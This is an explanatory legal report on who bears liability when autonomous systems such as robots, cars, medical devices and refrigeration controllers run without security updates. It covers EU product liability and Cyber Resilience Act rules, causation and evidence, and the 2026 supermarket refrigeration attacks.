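# Owner maintenance duties and liability when autonomous systems go unpatched

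## How security updates lapse, and the legal ideas needed to judge it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot, an insulin pump that sets its own dose or an AI agent that books travel. These systems run on complex software, which always contains flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make the system do something its owner did not authorise. A security update, or patch, is a software change that closes a known vulnerability. A system has lapsed when it runs without a security update that is available or that it needs, whatever the reason. The term does not imply that anyone is at fault.

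Suppose an attacker gets in through a vulnerability that an update would have closed, and someone is injured or loses money. The attacker ought to pay, but often nobody can find them or collect from them. The loss then falls on the maker (whoever manufactures the product or develops its software and sells it under their name), the owner (the person or organisation that holds and runs the system after sale), an insurer, or the victim. Choosing among them requires some knowledge of how updates reach machines and of a few legal ideas, most of which are older than software.

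### From flaw to confirmed fix

An update passes through six steps. Someone finds the flaw, the maker writes a fix, the maker releases it, the owner learns of it, a person or the device itself installs it, and someone confirms that it took effect.

Most of the early steps are the maker's responsibility. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, requires makers of products with digital elements to identify and document vulnerabilities, fix them without delay, distribute the updates securely, and send users messages that explain what they may need to do. Where practicable for the type of product, security updates must install automatically by default, but the user must be able to switch this off or postpone an update. Responsibility starts to pass from maker to owner with that option. Without automatic installation it passes sooner, because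 someone has to install the update, and Thiyagarajan, Bist and Nayak (2025) observe in *The Hidden Dangers of Outdated Software* that non-technical users in particular tend to put this off.

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also describes what can go wrong when installing a patch. The patch may come from a rogue source, so someone should check that it is authentic. It may do nothing until the device restarts. It may change other security settings, or break something and force the organisation to remove it. Months later, a technician may bring the vulnerability back by restoring an old version from a backup or resetting the device to its factory state. An owner can therefore believe in good faith that a robot is up to date when it is not, which is why confirming the update is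 a separate step.

Some delays are sensible, because an organisation may have to test a patch first or wait for a planned shutdown. Souppaya and Scarfone note that in heavily regulated sectors, the maker of equipment that affects human safety may require customers to update on a delayed schedule, because each update must first be tested and certified. A customer who installs the patch sooner may void the warranty. In the meantime, the owner can switch off the vulnerable feature, isolate the device from the network or take it out of service, but only a patch or a newer version removes the vulnerability and keeps everything working.

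### What a published fix gives away

Releasing a security fix usually puts machines that have not installed it at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the change to locate the flaw. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested how well AI models can work out a security flaw from its fix. The first test used 18 recent fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The models received the changed code, the name of the component, a severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after each fix, but no description of the flaw and no internet access. The most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked out how to trigger 14 of the 18 flaws. It also triggered 18 of 21 flaws in the core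 of Windows, where it had no source code but did have Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. Triggering a flaw falls short of a usable attack, but the same model built complete exploits for eight flaws in each group. A real attacker would still have to find targets and reach them, but the hardest piece of expert work, which used to take weeks, now takes such a model hours.

Makers have only a limited answer to this. The Cyber Resilience Act lets them, in justified cases, withhold the description of a fixed vulnerability until users have had the chance to install the patch, but attackers can still take the patch itself apart. Open-source projects are more exposed still, because attackers can sometimes read a fix in public code before ordinary users have a release that contains it. For the Firefox fixes in the study, the median wait for a release was 19 days.

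Whether a flaw is public affects blame. Before outsiders know of it, an unpatched system carries the ordinary risk of all software. Once the flaw is published, strangers can look it up, and a maker who is slow to ship a fix or an owner who is slow to install it prolongs the exposure.

### Five kinds of lapse

The chain can break in five ways that matter for liability.

1. The maker wrote no fix. Example: a researcher reports that a home robot obeys commands from strangers, and a year later the maker has done nothing.
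2. The maker wrote a fix, but it did not reach the device. Example: a carmaker sends out a fix in stages, and an attacker takes over a car whose turn would have come the following month.
3. The fix reached the device, and the owner did not install it. Example: a hospital pump displays an update notice for six weeks, and the staff keep postponing it.
4. The maker withheld the fix because a subscription had ended. Example: a farmer stops paying for a robot tractor's service plan, and the security updates stop too.
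5. Support had ended, or the maker had closed. Example: a delivery robot still works after eight years, but the company behind its software went bankrupt in the fifth.

Some cases are borderline. If the maker posts a fix on its website without telling anyone, and the owner has to install it by hand, the fix belongs with those that did not reach the device, because the owner is in much the same position. A patch that the owner downloads but never activates with a restart belongs with fixes that the owner did not install.

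A flaw may have no fix because the maker knew about it and did nothing, or because only the attacker knew about it until the attack (a "zero-day" attack). The machine is equally exposed in both cases, but only the first suggests that the maker did something wrong.

A single device can also move from one kind of lapse to another. It may have no fix available in January, a fix that a staged release has not yet delivered in February, and an ignored update notice on its screen in March. Attacks in February and March would raise different questions about different people, even though the flaw is the same.

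Makers stop supporting products for an economic reason that will not go away. In *Who Pays?* (2017), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin supposes that supporting a product costs *s* a year and that people keep using it for *n* years after an initial warranty-like period. Someone then has to pay *n* × *s*, and *n* can be large, since a desktop computer may last five or six years and a car decades. A rich company can absorb that cost, but a small developer may be unable to, or may no longer exist. The support period, during which the maker supplies security updates, can therefore easily be shorter than the machine's working life.

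### The legal ideas

Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts*, a legal teaching text, describes the usual standard as what an ordinary, prudent person would do in similar circumstances. A shopkeeper is negligent if a customer slips on spilled oil that has been left on the floor all afternoon, but probably not if the customer slips seconds after the spill.

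Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. If a bottle of lemonade explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler pays even if it ran its factory impeccably. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Council of the European Union, 2024), the claimant must still normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Contributory fault is the injured person's own carelessness. If a speeding driver hits a cyclist who is riding at night without lights, and the court puts a quarter of the blame on the cyclist, the cyclist recovers three quarters of the loss. Under an older rule, any fault by the cyclist could defeat the whole claim. European legal systems moved to proportional reduction during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Contributory Negligence (Contributory Conduct or Activity)*. The great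 majority of US states have also dropped the older rule, according to FindLaw, and American lawyers call the newer approach comparative negligence.

Joint and several liability means that a victim can collect the full loss from any one of the people liable for it. If two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, the pedestrian may claim everything from whichever driver has money or insurance. In an example from the Law Commission of Ontario, three defendants are 70, 20 and 10 per cent responsible for a loss of $100,000, and the claimant may collect the entire amount from the one who is 20 per cent responsible. Open Casebook warns that usage of the term differs between jurisdictions, so readers cannot tell from the term alone who owes what.

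Recourse is the right of someone who has paid the victim to recover all or part of the money from another responsible party. For example, a restaurant that compensates a diner for food poisoning may then claim from the supplier of the bad oysters. In the Ontario example, the defendant who paid everything may seek $70,000 and $10,000 from the other two (common-law lawyers call this contribution). The defendant can recover only what the others are able to pay, so a bankrupt co-defendant can leave someone who was 20 per cent responsible with far more than 20 per cent of the bill.

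### Three claimants

The same lapse can produce quite different results depending on who is claiming. Suppose the maker of a robot mower was slow to release a fix for a vulnerability, the owner then ignored the fix for months, and an attacker took control of the mower and caused injuries that cost €100,000. A court finds the maker 70 per cent at fault and the owner 30 per cent, in a legal system that has proportional reduction and joint and several liability.

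| Who claims against the maker | Amount from the maker | Who bears the other €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The injured owner | €70,000 | The owner |
| An injured bystander | €100,000 | The owner, if the maker's recourse succeeds |
| An insurer that paid the injured owner in full | €70,000 | The insurer |

An owner who could have installed the update but carelessly did not has a reduced claim against the maker. A neighbour walking past had no say in whether it was installed, so the owner's share of the blame does not reduce what the neighbour receives. The neighbour can claim the whole sum from either the maker or the owner, who then settle their shares between themselves. If one of them cannot pay, the other bears the loss.

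The table assumes that the maker is liable, but that may not hold if the owner failed to install a fix. Under the EU directive, a maker may escape liability for a missing update if installing it was beyond the maker's control. The bystander may then have a claim only against the owner, who may have neither insurance nor savings.

An insurer that has paid usually takes over the claim of the person it paid, which lawyers call subrogation. It takes the claim with its weaknesses, so an insurer that compensated a careless owner can recover no more than the owner could have. If the insurer covered the owner's liability to others and paid the neighbour €100,000, it would again seek €70,000 from the maker, this time through the owner's right of recourse. An insurer's claim therefore depends on whom it paid and under what kind of policy.

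### The order of the questions

The order in which a court or an insurer takes up these issues matters, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. If the attacker came in through some other flaw, for instance, the missing update may have nothing to do with the loss, and nobody needs to ask who should have installed it. A workable order is this:

1. Which kind of lapse was it, and did it cause the harm?
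2. Did the maker owe the update?
3. What did the owner have to do, and how quickly?
4. What changes if a subscription had run out, support had ended or the maker had closed?
5. How far does the attacker's crime relieve the maker or the owner?
6. If the system is a car or a medical device, do special rules apply?
7. How do the maker, the owner and the insurer divide the loss?
8. If the system is a robot or an AI agent, who is able to patch it, and which of the existing liability rules should apply?

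## Reconstructing the lapse and proving that it caused the harm

To determine which kind of lapse occurred, an investigator has to put six dates in order: when the maker learned of the flaw, when it released a fix, when the owner received and saw a notice, when the owner had a real chance to install the fix, when the attacker got in, and when the harm happened. Each date needs a record to support it, and several parties usually hold those records.

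### Six dates and who can prove them

| Date | Records that help prove it | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The maker learned of the flaw | Researcher's report, internal fault tickets, reports to regulators | Maker, researcher, regulator |
| The maker released a fix | Release notes, security advisory | Maker, often in public |
| The owner received and saw a notice | Email records, log of messages shown on the device | Maker and owner |
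| The owner could install the fix | Update-server logs, maintenance schedule, service contract | Maker, owner, maintenance contractor |
| The attacker got in | Device logs, network logs, account history | Owner, or whoever manages the system remotely |
| The harm happened | Vehicle data recorder, independent sensors, medical or fire reports | Owner, hospital, emergency services, insurer |

The first date is the hardest for an outsider to prove, because the best evidence is in the maker's files. But researchers who report flaws keep copies of their emails, and the maker must have known of the flaw by the time a fix was published. Regulators may also hold evidence, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires makers to report attacks that exploit their products, including products at the end of their life (Martin, *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers*, 2026).

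Danfoss' *Post-Authentication Vulnerabilities* (2025) is a good example of a record that documents the release of a fix. The notice, from a Danish company that makes refrigeration controllers for supermarkets, gives the publication date (1 August 2025), the affected versions (everything before 4.3.1), the severity of each flaw and the version that closes them. This proves that a fix existed, but not that it reached a given device. To prove that, an investigator needs the update server's log, which can show when the maker offered the update to that device, whether the download finished and which version the device reported afterwards.

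It is easier to prove that a maker sent a notice than that an owner read it. Climate Control News' *Warning to update controllers* (2026) relayed advice that customers update Danfoss controllers as soon as possible, so a refrigeration contractor would struggle to argue that the information was unavailable. A shop manager who does not read the trade press has a better excuse. An owner may also have seen the notice but been unable to act on it. In October 2026, attackers hijacked freezers at the French supermarket chain Intermarché. According to Heaton (2026), in *Who can switch off the equipment your business runs on?*, the chain's owner said that Danfoss, not the stores, managed the refrigeration systems. If so, the service contract matters more than any notice a store manager received.

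Cars have more formal records. UN Regulation 156, the international rule on vehicle software updates, requires carmakers to track the software versions in approved systems. It also provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, that an inspector can check. The identifier has to change only when an update affects the vehicle's approval, so a small security patch may leave it unchanged. An investigator therefore also needs the version number of the individual control unit and the carmaker's update history.

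A German legal study, Kleemann and Arzt's *Vertrauenswürdige IT für autonomes Fahren* (2023), distinguishes two recorders in automated cars. The driving-mode recorder stores whether a person or the system was driving, and the accident recorder stores data from around a crash. These help date the harm, but neither logs break-ins. Kleemann and Arzt also report the manufacturers' position that a car cannot currently collect data without linking it to the vehicle identification number. The link helps tie a record to one car but also makes the record personal data, so data protection law limits who may read it.

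Dating the intrusion can be difficult even with complete logs. In the refrigeration attacks, the intruders may have used only ordinary commands. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) points out that a malicious defrost and a technician's defrost can leave similar entries, so the log has to show which account gave the order, when, and what settings it changed. An entry recording only that defrosting began at 2 a.m. would not show whether an intruder or a technician started it.

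Owners also destroy evidence while trying to recover from a break-in. CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), an alert from France's national computer emergency team, advised owners who suspected a break-in to restrict network access, reset the controller to its factory state, install all available patches, change passwords and keys, check the accounts and reconfigure the device. These steps are sensible for getting a freezer running again, but a factory reset can wipe the logs, and the six steps do not include copying them first. An owner who expects to make a claim should copy the logs before doing anything else.

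Investigators need to date the harm separately from the intrusion, because an intrusion may cause no harm. On the night of 1 November 2026, attackers reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service to reach 110°C, according to *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the French security company Sekoia. Staff stepped in, and DomainTools Investigations credits independent monitoring with saving the stored products. A separate sensor is also useful after the event, because someone who controls only the refrigeration system cannot alter the sensor's temperature record.

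### Would the update have stopped the attack?

Once the dates are established, the causal question is whether the attack would have failed if the update had been installed in time. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the answer depends on what "in time" means for the person whose conduct is at issue.

An owner's delay caused the harm only if installing the update as promptly as the law expects would have prevented it. Suppose the maker releases a fix on Monday, a careful owner would take two weeks to test it, and the attack comes on Wednesday. The missing update let the attacker in, but the owner's delay did not cause the loss, because a careful owner would have been exposed too. If the maker was slow to release a fix, the test is whether an earlier release would have prevented the harm, which depends partly on the owner's habits. If the owner had ignored every update notice for three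 years, the maker can argue that the owner would not have installed an earlier fix either.

Investigators can test whether the update would have stopped the attack by repeating the attacker's method on two copies of the machine, one with the update and one without. A maker with many machines in use can also compare those that had the update with those that didn't. Suppose a carmaker has 10,000 connected cars, and 8,000 had the update before an attack. The attacker takes over 48 of the 2,000 cars without it (2.4 per cent) and 12 of the 8,000 cars with it (0.15 per cent). At the lower rate, the attacker would have taken over about three of the 2,000 cars even with the update, so the update would probably have protected about 45 of the 48. That is strong evidence in the case of any one of those owners, though it may overstate the update's effect a little, since people who install updates promptly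 may also choose better passwords.

One way the causal claim can fail is that the intrusion came before the fix. The date that matters is that of the first entry, which can be months before the harm. An attacker may get into a robot mower in February, add a hidden account and wait. The maker releases a fix in March and the owner installs it the same day, but the update leaves the hidden account in place, and in May the attacker uses it to drive the mower into someone. The owner's handling of the patch is then irrelevant, while a maker who had known of the flaw since the previous summer faces a serious risk of liability.

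The attacker may have used a different flaw, or none. If the intruder logged in with a stolen password, the missing patch did not cause the harm. Some attacks combine two flaws, one to get past the login and another to take control. Patching either would have stopped the attack, so the missing patch for either counts as a cause. The but-for test works badly when two open flaws would each have let the attacker in alone. Taken literally, it implies that neither was a cause, and many legal systems make exceptions to avoid that result.

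Finally, the harm might have happened anyway. The best-known example is the ransomware attack on Düsseldorf University Hospital in September 2020. The attackers got in through "widely used commercial add-on software" and hit about 30 servers, DW reported. On the night of 11 September, an ambulance taking a woman to the hospital had to divert to Wuppertal, 20 miles away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour (Fortune, 2020). She died shortly afterwards. Prosecutors opened a death investigation and ordered an autopsy, and the press described the case as possibly the first death from a cyberattack.

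Two months later the police withdrew that claim. According to Havryliuk's update to *Ransomware Attack Reportedly Linked to Hospital Patient Death* (2020), they named the woman's medical condition as the sole cause of death and found no link to the delay. The allegation of negligent manslaughter was dropped, but the investigation of the attack continued.

In this case, a claim over the death required proof that a missing update let the attackers in and that the attack caused the death. The second link was missing, so the claim would have failed even if someone had proved the first. A claim for the cost of restoring the servers would not have needed the second link. Criminal courts in many countries require more certainty than civil courts, so a collapsed prosecution does not always rule out compensation. However, a finding that the illness was the only cause of death would defeat both a prosecution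 and a civil claim over the death.

### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

The attacks on European supermarkets in the autumn of 2026 left enough published dates for a partial timeline.

- **2023.** Researchers document several flaws in Danfoss controllers, as Midnight Blue's *Don't bother patching*, a November 2026 article from a Dutch security firm, recounts.
- **1 August 2025.** Danfoss publishes its notice and tells customers to install version 4.3.1.
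- **9 August 2026.** Zaltzman (2026), in *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*, describes flaws that Danfoss has by then fixed, including a way to get round the login.
- **12 August 2026.** Climate Control News carries the advice to update.
- **11–12 October 2026.** Attackers force refrigeration systems at hundreds of French sites to heat up. On 12 October CERT-FR publishes its alert.
- **Within 48 hours of the attack.** Working attack code appears in public, according to Midnight Blue.
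- **1–2 November 2026.** A second wave hits about a dozen European countries.

The French attacks came more than 14 months after the Danfoss notice and nine weeks after the flaws were publicly described. That timeline looks bad for some owners but does not fit every store. The day after the first attack, Danfoss said that most of the affected systems were older products, according to B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026). By Heaton's account, Danfoss had stopped supporting one of the models in 2021 and phased out another in 2016, while some current models were running out-of-date software. The same night's attack therefore involved at least two kinds of lapse, failing to install an available fix and running machines that the maker no longer supported.

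Security firms also disagree about how the attackers got in. Sekoia describe the controllers they investigated as unpatched and exploited. DomainTools Investigations blame default passwords and settings on devices exposed to the internet. A claim against an owner who had not updated depends on which explanation is right, because an updated controller that still had its factory password would probably have obeyed the same command. The two flaws in the 2025 notice do not help the claimant, because an attacker has to log in before using them. The flaw that let an attacker bypass the login would support the claim better, but the claimant would have to show from the particular store's logs that the attacker used it there.

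A further complication is that even the latest software had flaws. In November, a Midnight Blue researcher took less than an hour to find six unknown flaws in version 5.3.2, the latest at the time, that let an outsider take over the controller without logging in. At least one such flaw was still open in early December. *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix* (gHale, 2026) reported that versions up to 5.4.0 were vulnerable, that a fix was on its way and that no known attack used the flaw. Midnight Blue advises owners to prioritise taking controllers off the open internet over patching them.

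This flaw is weak evidence that the attackers had another way in, so it does little to help an owner who skipped the updates argue that installing them would have made no difference. The but-for test depends on what these attackers would probably have done in October if the updates had been installed. Researchers found the flaw in November, and there was no sign that anyone had used it. The flaw does show that a claimant cannot simply assume that an up-to-date controller was safe.

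Britain also had a refrigeration flaw that month, but the order of events there was better. Consultants at Omega Systems found the flaw, and the security firm Pen Test Partners then discovered further openings and alerted the security services. The affected companies took their fridges off the open internet, and a fix followed, according to Claims Journal's *UK Finds Fix for Fridge And Freezer Vulnerability After European Hacks* (2026). The work was done in secret over about three weeks. The article does not name the maker or give the dates of discovery and release, so readers cannot judge from it whether the maker was slow. But the companies' decision to take their fridges off the open internet before the fix arrived would weaken the case of an owner whose only defence is that there was nothing yet to install.

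### When the maker holds the evidence

A person injured by a hijacked machine will rarely have the update-server logs or the maker's internal tickets. Article 9 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers obtaining evidence, and Article 10 covers what a court may assume when the evidence is insufficient.

Suppose a hijacked robot mower injures a neighbour, who sues the maker. Under Article 9 the case would run like this:

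1. The neighbour presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as witness statements and a published description of a flaw in that model.
2. On request, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. The court can require the maker to present the material in an accessible and understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is millions of lines of server logs.
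4. The maker can ask for evidence from the neighbour in turn, if it shows that it needs the evidence to counter the claim.

If the maker fails to disclose evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. It contains no matching presumption against a claimant who withholds evidence, so any penalty has to come from national law. Article 9 also covers only the parties to the case. If the mower's owner has the router logs but has not been sued, the neighbour has to rely on national rules to get them.

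Article 10 also eases the claimant's usual burden of proof in several situations.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
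| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Recital 46, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, applies the rule on broken safety requirements to a product that lacks the means to log its operation where EU or national law requires them. Without the recital, a maker could benefit from building a machine that records nothing, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the maker has. But the recital helps only where another law requires logging. A maker who was free to leave logs out, or who routinely deleted them after three months, may still have nothing to disclose. The claimant must then rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. Showing that the machine is complicated is not enough under that rule, because the claimant must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

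The rule on obvious malfunction may be less useful after a hack, because the maker can point out that a controller carrying out a forged command is working as built. The presumption of a causal link looks more promising. If the court has found the mower defective because it lacked a needed security update, an injury caused by an outsider who took control of it is the typical result of that defect. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the attacker used a stolen password. But the maker must then prove that the attacker got in another way, and missing logs make that harder. A claimant who establishes both defect and causation may still face one of the directive's defences.

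These rules would not help everyone harmed by attacks like those on the refrigeration systems. They apply to claims against makers and others in the supply chain, not to negligence claims against careless owners. Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A supermarket company that lost its frozen stock in October meets none of these last three conditions. A shopper burned in a fire caused by a hijacked controller could use Articles 9 and 10 if the maker first sold that controller after the cut-off date.

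## Deciding whether the maker owed the update

A maker can break a duty to supply updates without owing anyone compensation, for instance if it ignored a flaw that no attacker ever used. It can also be liable for an injury even if no law required it to release the update. In European Union law, the Cyber Resilience Act sets the duty, and the Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation. According to Recital 51, the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades".

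### Consumentenbond v Samsung

A Dutch case shows how hard it was to establish a duty to update before lawmakers wrote one down. The consumers' association Consumentenbond sued Samsung over its Android phones. When someone found a flaw in Android, Google supplied a patch, and Samsung decided which of its models would get it. The association wanted updates for two years after purchase, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable, while Android Police (2018) describes the demand as four years of updates for all of Samsung's phones.

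On 30 May 2018 the district court in The Hague ruled for Samsung. It held that the association had not shown that there were real security risks and that Samsung was doing too little about them. It declined to consider the demand for future updates because it concerned "future acts". An older phone's hardware might be unable to run some later fix, so the court would not order Samsung in advance to supply it. The court also found that Samsung was by then telling customers enough about its update policy, which it had begun to explain more clearly during the case.

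The ruling on proof hurt consumers most. Their lawyer, Christiaan Alberdingk Thijm, complained to Computable that the court wanted evidence of risk for every Samsung phone in every situation, although Google already rated the severity of each flaw and described what an attacker could do with it. Samsung answered that updates were only part of its protection, which also included the security platform and virus scanner on its phones. Those defences may indeed block attacks on any single flaw, but an outsider can hardly test this across dozens of models, and the court left that work to the association.

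A month later the Dutch government took a similar position in a written answer to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Alkaya (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken* (2018). The state secretary wrote that poor digital security could make a phone substandard under consumer law, but that this had to be judged case by case. She also described a draft EU law that would require sellers of digital content to supply security updates unless the consumer had expressly agreed to go without them, and a clause in the general terms and conditions would not count as agreement.

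### What the seller owes

The EU adopted a similar rule for goods that contain software. Under Article 7 of the Sale of Goods Directive (Directive 2019/771), which has applied since January 2022, the seller must tell consumers about updates and make sure they receive them, including the security updates that keep the product in line with the contract. The duty lasts as long as the consumer can reasonably expect, or at least two years if the contract provides for a continuous digital service, such as live maps for a robot mower.

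The duty to provide updates falls on the seller, who usually cannot write a patch. In *Update requirement for digital products*, guidance from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce, Geers (2022) therefore advises sellers to make agreements with manufacturers. She adds that the duty covers imported products, second-hand products and products that a business gives away.

A consumer who does not get the updates can ask the seller to put the product right and, if that fails, can seek a price reduction or a refund. The directive leaves compensation for injuries to national law, and it does not help a business that buys a warehouse robot. If a consumer fails to install an update within a reasonable time, the seller is not responsible for the resulting problem if it met two conditions. It must have told the consumer that the update was available and what would happen without it, and bad installation instructions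 must not have been the cause. The Product Liability Directive does not list such conditions.

### What the maker owes under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act makes the maker responsible for providing updates during a support period. The maker must base this period on how long people are likely to use the product, taking into account what users reasonably expect, what the product is for, and any other EU law on its lifetime. Article 13, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13 - 26)*, sets a minimum of five years unless the product's expected life is shorter, in which case support must match that life. A sensor with a sealed two-year battery may therefore need only two years of updates.

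A product that people can reasonably expect to use for more than five years needs a longer support period, as the compliance vendor Sorena AI points out. A maker that declares five years for a delivery robot with an expected life of ten would be open to challenge. The European Commission can also set longer minimums for whole categories of product if market data show that makers are choosing inadequate periods. Makers must keep each update available for at least ten years after issuing it or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. This helps an owner who resets an old machine and has to patch it again.

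The European Union's recitals to the Act fill in what the maker has to do during those years.

- The duty covers the whole product, including components from other companies. A maker cannot refuse to deal with a flaw because it sits in a supplier's code.
- Where technically feasible, security updates should come separately from new features, so that an owner does not have to accept a redesigned app to get a patch.
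- The maker may patch only the latest version of its software if users can move to that version free of charge and without buying new hardware.
- If a device such as a smartphone cannot run the latest operating system, the maker should keep patching the last version that it can run.

The Hague court would not order updates that an old phone's hardware might be unable to run. The Act's rule for older devices avoids much of this problem because it requires fixes to the software version the phone already runs.

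The automatic installation requirement does not cover products meant for professional networks, especially in critical and industrial settings, where an unexpected update could interrupt operations. The maker of a factory robot must still supply patches, but installing them is up to the factory.

The Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, even for products already on the market. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The duty to supply updates does not begin until December 2027 and in general covers only products that reach the market from then on. If attackers exploit a vulnerability in a robot mower sold in 2026, its maker therefore has to report it to the authorities, but the Act does not oblige the maker to fix it.

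The Act excludes several kinds of product, including medical devices, vehicles that need type approval and certified aviation products, because other EU rules already cover their cybersecurity. Of the machines discussed so far, the Act will cover the mower, the delivery robot and the refrigeration controller, but not the hospital pump or the self-driving car. Industrial robots will generally have to meet both the Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation.

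Regulators will enforce the Act with fines, and consumer associations will be able to bring representative actions over breaches that harm consumers. If Consumentenbond sued Samsung over a phone sold in 2028, it could point to a specific patch that the company had failed to supply during its declared support period. The association would no longer have to derive the whole duty to supply updates from a general right to a product of decent quality.

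### Britain's rule on stating a period

The United Kingdom requires less of makers. Under its product security regime, in force since April 2024, makers of consumer products that can connect to the internet must publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, with an end date. The law does not set a length for that period, so a maker can comply by publishing a short one.

The published date can still matter in a dispute. If a maker promised updates until December 2029 and stopped in 2027, its own statement can be used against it. A buyer who saw an accurate date of 2027 will find it harder to argue that updates should have continued. But the rule only requires makers to inform buyers, so a claim for compensation needs another legal basis, such as negligence, contract or product liability.

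### When a missing update makes the maker liable

Under Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than EU or national law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, a maker that withheld an update it had to supply will therefore find it hard to argue that its product was not defective.

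However, under Article 7(3) and recital 35, releasing a patch does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This rule is sensible because makers would otherwise have a reason to withhold fixes that a court might treat as admissions of a defect.

Of the defences available to the maker of a defective product, the most important here is in Article 11(1)(c), under which a maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This is fair for a kettle, which the maker cannot control after the sale, but the maker of a connected robot may be able to change its software every night. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence in several situations, including where the defect is due to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". This exception applies only if the matter is within the manufacturer's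 control, the directive's term for a maker's continuing hold over a product.

Article 4(5) sets out two conditions for this control. The first is that the maker supplies or modifies software, or authorises someone else to do so. The second is that the maker can supply updates, either itself or through a third party. The text puts neither "and" nor "or" between them. Reading them as alternatives makes better sense, because otherwise a maker could argue that it had lost control simply by ceasing to supply anything. On that reading, a maker that could have sent a fix but chose not to was still in control. How long the ability to supply updates lasts after support ends is a separate question.

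Control can also extend to other companies' software. Recital 50 gives the example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker, even though the defect arose after the sale. The same reasoning would apply to a home robot that the maker advertises with another company's voice assistant.

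A maker also has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the maker's own knowledge, and the relevant time includes the whole period of the maker's control. If a flaw that nobody could have found in 2027 becomes discoverable by 2030, a maker still in control in 2030 would lose the defence. This defence has always been hard to apply to ordinary coding errors.

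### If the flaw was there from the start

Recital 51 appears to protect a maker whose customer ignores a patch. Under the recital, liability for a missing update should not apply where supply or installation is beyond the maker's control, "for example where the owner of the product does not install an update". Summaries for businesses often frame the issue in terms of control. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), for instance, tells small software firms that they can be liable for faulty updates and omitted security updates for as long as they control the software. A reader could easily conclude that releasing the patch protects the maker from liability.

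In many cases, the structure of the articles suggests that the maker can still be liable when the owner fails to install an update. Article 11(2) is an exception to the defence that the defect arose after sale. The exception does not apply if installation was beyond the maker's control, so the maker may then use the defence. But it must prove that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, and most vulnerabilities are mistakes in the code that the maker shipped. Article 11 does not make the owner's failure to install a complete defence by itself, and a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it.

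Makers have two good replies. The first is that a vulnerability is not the same as a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect software without any mistakes. If the maker tested its software properly and patched the mistake promptly, the robot was as safe at sale as anyone could demand, and it became defective only when it kept running without the patch. The second is that recital 51 would rarely apply under the strict reading. If almost every patched flaw dates from before the sale, the recital's example of an owner failing to install an update would almost never help the maker, and lawmakers presumably did not choose that example to describe a rare case.

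No court has been able to rule on this because no product yet falls under the directive. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to decide when software errors justify compensation. The answer will most likely depend on where the flaw came from.

| Origin of the flaw | Does the owner's failure to install the patch free the maker? |
|---|---|
| The maker shipped a robot with a factory password that it knew outsiders could look up | Probably not, because the robot was defective at sale |
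| The maker shipped a coding error that ordinary testing would have caught | Probably not, for the same reason |
| The maker shipped an obscure error despite careful testing | Uncertain, because a court may find that the robot was safe enough at sale |
| A later update from the maker introduced the flaw | Probably not, because Article 11(2) separately covers defective updates |
| The robot's encryption was sound at sale, and attackers learned to break it years later | Probably yes, if the maker supplied a fix |

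The broken encryption is the clearest example of the "evolving cybersecurity risks" in recital 51, because the threat changed without any change to the robot itself. The maker responded to that threat. The factory password is the clearest case against the maker. That case will be even clearer from December 2027 for products under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with all available security patches installed.

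Cases in the middle row cause much of the difficulty, and they probably include a large share of real vulnerabilities. In the earlier mower example, the decision on such a case could determine whether the maker pays the bystander the full €100,000 or nothing, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction for the owner's neglect.

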